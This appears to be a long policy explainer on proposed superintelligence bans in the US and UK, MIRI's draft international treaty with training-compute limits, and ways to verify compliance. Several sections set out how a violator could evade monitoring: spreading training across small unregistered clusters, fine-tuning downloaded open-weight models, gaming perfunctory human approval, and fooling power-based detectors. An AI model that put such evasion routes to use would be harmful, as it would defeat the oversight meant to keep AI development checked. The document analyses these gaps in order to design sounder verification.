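Under the bill, developing a superintelligence, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk, would be a crime. So would facilitating its development, which includes work designed to improve a precursor skill. Good intentions would be no defence, so a security company that trained an AI to break into networks by itself could be guilty of the most serious offence in the bill, even if its aim was to find weaknesses before criminals did.

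Recklessness would probably matter more in practice, because few developers set out to build something that could defeat the police. Suppose a lab trains a model to write software and finds that the model has also become much better at hacking. The court would presume that the lab's work carried a substantial risk of helping to produce a superintelligence. It would then ask whether the lab had failed to consider that risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have stopped. Ignoring relevant precautions at the time would normally be enough to show recklessness.

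A lab could cite its own extra precautions in its defense, but only those designed to prevent superintelligence, not those meant to manage its risks after it is developed. Alignment research, which is central to much of the leading labs' case for continuing, would therefore do little to help a defendant, although a judge could consider it at sentencing.

#### Penalties

An individual could go to prison for life. A company could pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever was greater. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine would be £2 billion. For each day it continued the forbidden work, the court could add up to 5% of its average daily turnover. That turnover is about £54.8 million, so the company could pay up to £2.74 million more a day, or £274 million after 100 days.

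The maximum fine is £18 million for any company with a turnover below £180 million. A start-up with billions of pounds from investors and no sales would therefore risk a fine of only £18 million, and no daily fine. Other penalties might deter it more. Its executives could go to prison, and the court would have to order the forfeiture and destruction of the model's weights, training data, code and hardware, unless investigators needed them as evidence.

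People convicted of automated AI research would face the same penalties as people convicted of building a superintelligence.

#### Emergency powers and the reach of the law

Inspectors could enter business premises, test an AI system and forbid the company to watch the test. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level in a precursor skill. The Home Secretary could do this even if the company had broken no rule, and could renew the order after explaining the reasons to Parliament.

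Sobel had also proposed emergency powers in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister shut down British data centres as a last resort in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. The amendment defines superintelligence differently, as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The system must be able to do all three by itself. Under the later bill, a system that people direct could count, and threatening national security would be enough. If Parliament passed both, British law would define superintelligence in two different ways.

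The bill would apply only to activities carried out in the United Kingdom, including any project that has a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps there. It could still apply to researchers in London who designed a model and trained it on computers in Texas, but it would not apply to a company that did all its work in California. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be the most affected and have the most reason to move. To address development elsewhere, the bill would require the government to seek an international ban and to convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year.

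### Testing the definitions on hard cases

#### A model that proves theorems

In late 2026 a frontier model can contribute to the proof of a famous theorem, write programs, translate and answer legal questions. Whether it beats "human cognitive performance" in most tasks depends on which humans a court compares it with. Suppose experts tested the model on 100 tasks, and it beat the average adult at 90 of them but the best specialist at only 30. The ban would cover the model only if the court compared it with the average adult. The result would also depend on the choice of tasks, because the model would compare better with people on written questions than on work such as running a school for a year.

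The word "most" is less precise than it seems, because there is no agreed list of human cognitive domains. Mathematics could count as one domain or fifty. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give fair warning, and they often resolve real doubt about what such a law means in the defendant's favour. A developer would have a good argument on both grounds, at least until regulators published a list of tests.

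The precursor rules would probably cover the same model anyway. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". As Reason notes, the bill lists both abilities, so by its sponsors' description it would outlaw systems that frontier labs already have. Because the rule covers possession, it would also apply to anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of these abilities.

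The bill's pause ends when the department is ready, but its ban on precursors appears to have no end date. The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop today's frontier, since the bill includes a pause, but after the pause a company might still have to remove abilities its customers already use before it could get a charter. Removing them might also make the model less useful for harmless work, because a model that is good at repairing software is usually good at finding ways to break it.

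The British definition depends on a model's hacking ability, not its talent for mathematics. AI agents have already breached government systems in Australia and the United States, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). A prosecutor might argue that a system able to do this in Britain can "subvert" the government. The defence would answer that breaking into a website or database falls far short of serious damage to national security. On present evidence the defence would probably win, but its case would weaken as models got better at hacking.

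#### A system that only discovers drugs

Suppose a narrow AI system proposes molecules that might treat a disease, and chemists decide which ones to make. The system does not outperform people in most domains and cannot disempower anyone, so it is not a superintelligence under either bill. If its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the American pause would not affect it.

A system that can predict which molecules will act on the human body might still have a precursor trait in the United States, because it may also help someone design a poison and the American list includes the ability to help with chemical weapons. Casar presumably doesn't want to ban such a tool, since he said he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs" and that the bill would not pause all AI. The law could protect it by counting help with chemical weapons as a precursor trait only if the help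 goes well beyond what a chemist can get from existing software.

The British draft handles this case better. The chemists direct the important steps, so the system does not develop dangerous technology independently and lacks the precursor skill. If the company connected it to a robotic laboratory and let it choose, make and test compounds without supervision, it could have that skill. Improving its ability to produce dangerous chemicals could then be a crime, even if the company only wanted to cure cancer.

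#### A company that uses AI to do AI research

The largest labs increasingly use their own AI to run experiments, write code and drive research, according to Rep. George Whitesides' office (*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lawyers could argue over whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and whether a model that does half of the work can "automate" the process. The company would need to win both arguments, because either ability is enough for the ban to apply.

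Under the draft British law, the same company's liability would depend on how closely people supervised the work. The draft forbids research in which an AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning that it influences the aims, designs or methods without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage. For example, an engineer might ask a model to make a training program faster, and the model might generate forty changes, test them overnight and keep the best six. If this was part of a substantial effort to automate research and nobody approved the methods in advance, it looks like a crime, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Labs would have to stop letting AI agents run experiments this way in Britain.

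They could continue using AI assistance if a person approved each stage, but the draft does not say how carefully that person must review the work. Its definition of precursor skills does not count human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The passage on automated research has no such wording, so a lab might try to comply by having an employee click "approve" at each stage without checking anything. Adding that wording would close the gap, though inspectors would then have to judge whether an engineer had understood a proposal before approving it.

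Some legislators would rather measure automated research than forbid it. Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act to track how well frontier models can do AI research by themselves. A monitoring law can work with a rough definition, since a company loses little by reporting too much. But it does nothing to stop a company whose reports are alarming. The reports could still help legislators write a later ban in more precise terms than "could lead to" superintelligence.

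### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill was close to becoming law. In the United States, a few AI company employees endorsed the ban, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced it, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

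The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January. In an interview released on November 11, Casar said that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Such a bill may be easier to pass, but it would still have to define recursive self-improvement. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which, as Reason observes, uses the term once and does not define it.

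Sobel's bill had more prominent backers than a backbencher's bill usually does. On September 11, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it, to build "a coalition of the willing", and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*).

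The government had already said that the bill was not the right approach, but it had not ruled out narrower measures against risks to national security, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* on the day Sobel introduced the bill. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) had acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but said that the possibility "must be taken seriously". A month after the letter, the government was still struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

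Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law but does not guarantee time to debate it. Such bills are unlikely to go further unless they are high in the queue for a second reading or nobody objects, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks British legislation. Sobel presented the bill as a way to "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

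Its second reading was due on November 13, but MPs apparently did not debate it that day. Davies described a debate planned for November 19 as the first in the House of Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Ben Lake, the Welsh nationalist MP who secured that debate, planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence", a term Parliament would also have to define.

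## Designing an international agreement

Both bills would leave developers abroad free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Catching up only means reaching the point where the leaders stopped, and nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies. Still, on these estimates a national ban would provide months of extra time, and the problems its supporters want solved first could take decades.

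The fullest design for a worldwide ban is the draft agreement that Scher and three co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released in November 2025 and have since revised. Its fifteen articles borrow heavily from arms control, especially the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026. They describe the draft's numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to study and revise.

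### Who would join and who would decide

The United States and China would have to join first, because most frontier developers are in those two countries and an agreement without either would fail. They would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other members and would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, check training runs and classify research. The body's director-general could tighten a limit immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

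Other countries would have little say. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, was much more like the United Nations. It had a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected countries, and a conference in which every member had one vote. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster and reflects where the power over AI lies. But countries such as India or France may be less willing to join a treaty with a small council, because they would take on the duties of membership without a vote.

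The consensus rule also weakens enforcement against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. Under the current draft, a challenge inspection, meaning a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the council's consensus, so each country could veto inspections on its own territory. The earlier version required only a majority of the council. A veto would keep inspectors out, but it would at least arouse suspicion, because each power would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learned.

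Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, needs special treatment because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues propose copying its existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

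### The limits on training

Article I forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is close to the second part of the American bill's definition, and nobody could safely test for either. The draft therefore relies on limits on training compute. It treats any unauthorised training above those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove a lab's intent.

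| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Forbidden |

For a run in the monitored band, the developer would give the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if it found worrying abilities.

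These limits are far below the compute used to train frontier models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that limit. A 10²⁴ FLOP training run cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. MIRI's researchers would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can measure those before training.

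MIRI's researchers set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence needs. They call the upper limit a "gamble" that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. The lower limit is a gamble that illegal research after that date will not make 10²² FLOP enough to train one. Both gambles get riskier the later the agreement starts, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed. The researchers had roughly imagined it taking effect within one or two years.

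The separate limit on further training exists because developers have published the weights of many models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody can stop people from running those models, but governments might be able to stop people from making them much more capable.

### Which computers governments would register

Members would have to register and monitor every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Hobbyists would rarely own one.

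The size of the cluster determines how long an unregistered developer would need to reach each training limit. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format and twice as many in an 8-bit format. If it uses the 8-bit format and spends half its capacity on useful work, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic, it performs about 989 trillion useful operations a second, and 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶.

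- To reach 10²² FLOP, the cluster needs about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- To reach 10²⁴ FLOP, it needs a hundred times as long, or two years.

The owner of the largest unregistered cluster could reach the monitored band in a week without any inspector knowing, but would need two years of continuous training to reach the forbidden band. A run that long is impractical, and somebody might notice it. A cluster of 10,000 chips could reach the forbidden band in just over a day, so the limit on training would mean little without the register.

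The chip limit and the training limit work less well together for existing models. Somebody could download an open-weight model that predates the agreement and train it past the legal limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days, using 16 chips that nobody had to register. Scher and colleagues mention lowering the chip limit to 8, which would double the time, but smaller clusters are harder to find. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor even clusters of 16. Article V gives members 120 days to register every covered cluster, but the timetable in the draft's appendix allows two years for the smallest.

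A developer might also spread the work over many small sites connected by the internet. The draft always forbade this, but an evader could have collected thousands of chips in groups below the registration limit and, if inspectors found one group, denied that it was part of a larger network. *MIRI's Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause (2026)* describes a simulation of such networks that led to a change in the draft, which now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the total for 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and forces the evader to use five times as many sites.

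### Restrictions on research

Because better algorithms could undo the compute limits, Article VIII also restricts four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

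The technical body would classify each restricted project as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled projects would be open to its review. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. The body could extend the restrictions to approaches unlike today's neural networks, because one of them might need far fewer chips.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but the effects within AI would be large. The rule on chip design alone would stop Nvidia from improving the products that earn most of its money.

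The boundary between permitted and restricted research would also be hard to draw. Suppose a hospital team finds a way to train a scan-reading model with a tenth of the usual computation. The draft encourages research on medical diagnosis. But if the same method cut the computation needed to train general-purpose models tenfold, the technical body could restrict it, and the team might have to report its discovery through a secure channel instead of publishing it.

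In the United States, such a rule might not survive in court. Its closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private company. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this "born secret" doctrine violates the right to free speech. A 1979 case might have settled the question, but the government, which was trying to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, dropped it. AI researchers whose careers depended on the answer would have good reason to sue.

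### What would stay legal

People could keep using today's AI models, including those trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are but would be monitored. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a shared facility and use them remotely. Factories could keep making AI chips, although the council could cap annual production to prevent stockpiling.

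The technical body could also approve training runs above the upper limit for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations. This partly answers the objection that safety researchers need stronger models to study. But either member of the council could veto an exception, and probably would if the stronger model looked useful for anything else.

Owners would have to switch off any group of chips if inspectors could not establish what it was doing, even if it was providing ordinary services. Running an existing model takes much less communication between chips than training a new one, so slower cables could help prevent training while still allowing existing models to run.

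Allowing people to use existing models also makes sense only if those models are safe to run. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that once an AI could substantially automate AI research, an agreement would have to control how people used finished models, which would require more invasive monitoring. Since frontier labs already use their models for much of this research, an agreement signed in December 2026 would probably need stricter rules on use than the draft contains.

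### Countries that stay out or leave

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join. A non-member could still rent monitored chips in a member country, though members could stop these rentals too.

If there were credible evidence that any state was building superintelligence, or was about to, a member could take what the draft calls protective actions, including sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, members would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was gone, but it would not need the council's permission.

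Members would promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation, but non-members would have made no such promise. The provision would be most dangerous between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons and the attacker could veto any finding that it had acted wrongly. Scher and colleagues reply that governments would act in self-defence regardless of a treaty's terms, and that explicit rules make abuse less likely. They cite the Israeli and American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as one precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

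The agreement has no end date. A member could leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, wording taken from older arms treaties. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its registered clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut the centres down, or that AI chips could be designed to need regular permission from several countries to keep working.

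### Reaching the agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. Appendix C of their paper describes a hypothetical route in six stages, without dates:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips and paying for research on verification.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other of large training runs.
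3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to check them.
4. The full agreement takes effect and more countries join.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, and on problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The last stage makes the ban conditional, although the halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, and a single development project under global monitoring.

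The early stages would give governments something to do before they are ready for a halt, and the first two would be useful even if the rest never followed. But these stages would take time, and the compute limits would become less safe in the meantime. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* recommends against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand".

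### The 2023 compute cap and ControlAI's proposal

Before MIRI's draft, Miotti (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. His treaty is much shorter than MIRI's and leaves most of the mechanisms for implementing it to later talks.

| | Miotti's 2023 draft | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
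| Oversight begins at | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Training forbidden above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Existing models above the upper limit | Forbidden | Legal to use |
| Research on better algorithms | No separate restriction | Restricted |
| Main institution | An agency that members would negotiate later | A council of the United States and China, with a technical body |
| When the ban could end | When the agency has compelling evidence of safety | When the council agrees that conditions are safe |
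| Notice for leaving | 6 months | 12 months |

Miotti's treaty would have banned developing, possessing or using models above the limit. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so its users would have lost access to it. The treaty would also have banned human-level AI, whereas MIRI's draft names only superintelligence, though the draft's compute limits might prevent both. The 16 H100s in the example above would reach 10²¹ FLOP in less than 18 hours, so even a university laboratory could have come under the 2023 rules.

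Miotti's treaty would have come into force once any two countries ratified it, even if neither had a frontier developer. That would have made it easy to start, but other countries could easily have ignored it. Scher and colleagues' agreement cannot begin until the two countries that could make a ban work have both joined. Both drafts set the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but this limit is more permissive in the later draft because that much compute can train a more capable model now than it could in 2023.

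Miotti, who now runs ControlAI, still wants a treaty. ControlAI's Canadian campaign statement describes the prohibition it wants as a "trust but verify" regime. The group's British bill better shows how its thinking has changed, since it relies on rules about precursors instead of a limit in FLOP. Such rules would not go out of date whenever algorithms improved, but inspectors would have less to count. The only international institution in the bill is a regular meeting of ministers. Negotiators would still have to settle who could change the rules and whether the prohibition should ever end.

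### Costs and criticisms

Under MIRI's draft, the world would forgo whatever benefits more capable general models would have brought, possibly for decades, although the exceptions for medicine and other narrow uses would preserve some of them. The American lead would shrink as other countries caught up, because the most advanced models would no longer be improving. A Chinese inspector could block a training run in California, and both governments would receive information about every declared run. Scher and colleagues accept that sharing this information could leak sensitive details and that financial markets would suffer.

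They also concede that governments could abuse the system. It would gather AI chips in a limited number of places, monitor training and keep track of researchers, and an authoritarian government might welcome all of these powers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. To limit abuse, they would define official powers narrowly, share control between countries and require openness. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but someone who thinks it is remote would see much less benefit in accepting the surveillance.

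Letting countries keep their chips is also a compromise, because a country that broke the agreement could immediately use its existing data centres for banned work. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose today's AI services.

Some outside critics think the limits are much too strict. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about 1,000 years at the speed in the example. Those runs have not caused a catastrophe, so the critics ask why the limit could not be 64 chips, which would still need about 25 years even if better algorithms cut the computation tenfold. MIRI answers that nobody knows where the danger begins and that better algorithms could do far more with the same computation. This is a reason for caution,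 but a weaker one if the restrictions on research prevent those algorithms from being developed. A more practical answer is that 64 chips would reach the draft's upper limit on training computation in six months, so raising the chip limit would mean reconsidering the computation limit too.

Other critics fear that no compute limit can be strict enough. If somebody discovered how to train a superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, a single H100 could do it in about 28 hours, and inspectors could not watch every chip. Scher and colleagues agree that their plan depends on AI continuing to need large amounts of computation, but they think the plan would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon. After such a discovery, the restrictions on research would be almost the only protection left, and a few people with ordinary hardware could break them.

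The draft is also vague about how the halt would end. Since the council acts by consensus, either power could keep the ban in place after the other had decided it was safe to resume, and the other might then withdraw. Some critics would rather slow AI down than stop it, because a long halt might end in a sudden rush. Defenders of the draft answer that governments able to stop AI development could also choose to restart it slowly, though the governments in power thirty years from now might no longer be cooperating. A treaty could instead set a fixed first term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming. Governments would then have to decide by a known date, but developers would also know when to be ready to resume.

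## Checking that no one is breaking the ban

A government that stops its own AI companies will want proof that its rivals have stopped theirs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three jobs: tracking every new AI chip, finding the chips that already exist, and making sure that chips in known data centres are not used for anything forbidden. They think finding hidden chips is the job most likely to fail, but when they compared eight proposals for international agreements, they found that most of the attention had gone to monitoring known chips.

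Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, although most of the methods they describe need years of research. Until those methods are ready, governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are also hopeful about verification, but they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas MIRI's draft agreement would cover any cluster of more than 16 chips.

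| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss | What it reveals | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring factories | New chips that disappear before installation | Chips sold earlier | Production volumes and customers | Largely, if inspectors get access |
| Sales records | Large purchases that the buyer did not declare | Smuggled and resold chips | Who buys chips, including secret state programmes | Yes |
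| Chips that report their location | Chips that move without notice | Older chips, and chips whose security somebody has broken | A rough location | No |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Small or well-hidden ones | Little | Yes, for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips at a known site | Sites nobody suspects | The site's layout, and perhaps military work | Yes |
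| Checks on what chips compute | Forbidden training at a known site | Anything on hidden chips | Possibly models, code and data | Only in part |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any violation that enough people know about | Small, loyal teams | Whatever the witness knows | Yes, but with unknown reliability |

### Making and selling chips

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies make the special memory these chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Scher estimates that about three factories produce the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip there and follow it through packaging and testing to a registered data centre. They could tell AI chips from phone chips by features such as their large memory. Koopmanschap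 and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. China's emerging chip industry would need inspectors too. Under MIRI's draft, a factory that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Sales records help identify the owners of chips that left the factory before inspectors arrived, though even a complete list of owners would not show where each chip is. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

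### Finding the data centres

A chip could report its location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and colleagues think chips secure enough to resist a capable state are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to count chips in person, install cameras and approve every relocation of chips in advance.

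Satellites can find large data centres without anybody's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state breaking the ban would try to hide its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out.

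Electricity records have similar limits. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to look at each one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, roughly the demand of 100 H100 chips, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much, so the smaller data centres would be hard to pick out.

The sites that satellites miss are large enough to reach the draft's upper training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would reach it in 12 days and 100 in about four months. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare forbid training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which even 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach. A higher limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it permits more capable models.

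Inspectors can settle most doubts about a site once they are inside, because a data centre is unmistakable. Under the draft, a country would have to admit them within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year, so investigators would need good evidence before choosing a target. The draft also allows more limited access to sensitive military and intelligence sites. Governments would probably insist on this, but a state might hide forbidden work at those sites.

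### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors at a registered data centre would have to distinguish permitted work, such as running an existing model for customers, from forbidden training. The operator could record every job and how long it took. Inspectors could then re-run a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted, confirm the results, and check that there was too little unexplained computing time for a forbidden training run.

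The accounts would have to be very accurate. Suppose the operator of a site with 10,000 H100s can account for 95% of its computing time over 30 days. The other 5% is 360,000 chip-hours, enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed above, which is more than the draft allows. Re-running jobs would also require the operator's code and data, which could expose valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart call a computing centre that rival states would both trust "a tall order".

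Power use reveals less about a company's models, but it is also less reliable evidence. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to recognise training from readings that chips already report, without slowing the chips down. They tested 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, and 59 jobs that involved no training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection rules on five kinds of computing that were not training but had a similar rhythm. Every rule labelled all five as training at least 97% of the time, and two of the rules also missed one kind of real training in about half the recordings. Inspectors could use power readings to decide where to look, but the readings are weak evidence for an accusation.

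Inspectors could instead make large-scale training impractical by slowing the connections between chips, because training depends on fast connections much more than ordinary use does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. This needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anybody's code. But 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, so the draft's limits would require smaller groups or additional checks. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken the restriction further.

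Other devices are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could check it later. Another design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. Features built into the chip itself could reveal the most about what it computes, but each country would have to trust the chip's maker.

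### Why a fixed limit weakens

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as developers find better methods and prepare better training data. For example, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on a standard test of knowledge, although both took about the same computation to train.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the computation needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it falls between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues had earlier estimated about sixfold, also with wide uncertainty, by comparing models across 38 tests in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers how quickly later developers can match what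 others have already achieved, and gives a forecast of about twentyfold over the following year. That measure may be the most relevant to a ban, because a violator would begin by catching up.

If the value of each operation grew tenfold a year, it would be 1,000 times greater after three years. A training run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could then produce a model that would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, about twice the computation in the largest training runs so far. The table shows how much this result depends on the rate of progress.

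| Yearly improvement | Source of the rate | What 10²⁴ FLOP would be worth after three years, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10²⁷ |
| 20 times | MIRI | 8 × 10²⁷ |

The limit on unregistered clusters would also become less effective over time. Even at the slowest of these rates, it would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years to give the same protection. Governments would then have to monitor individual chips, and soon ordinary computers.

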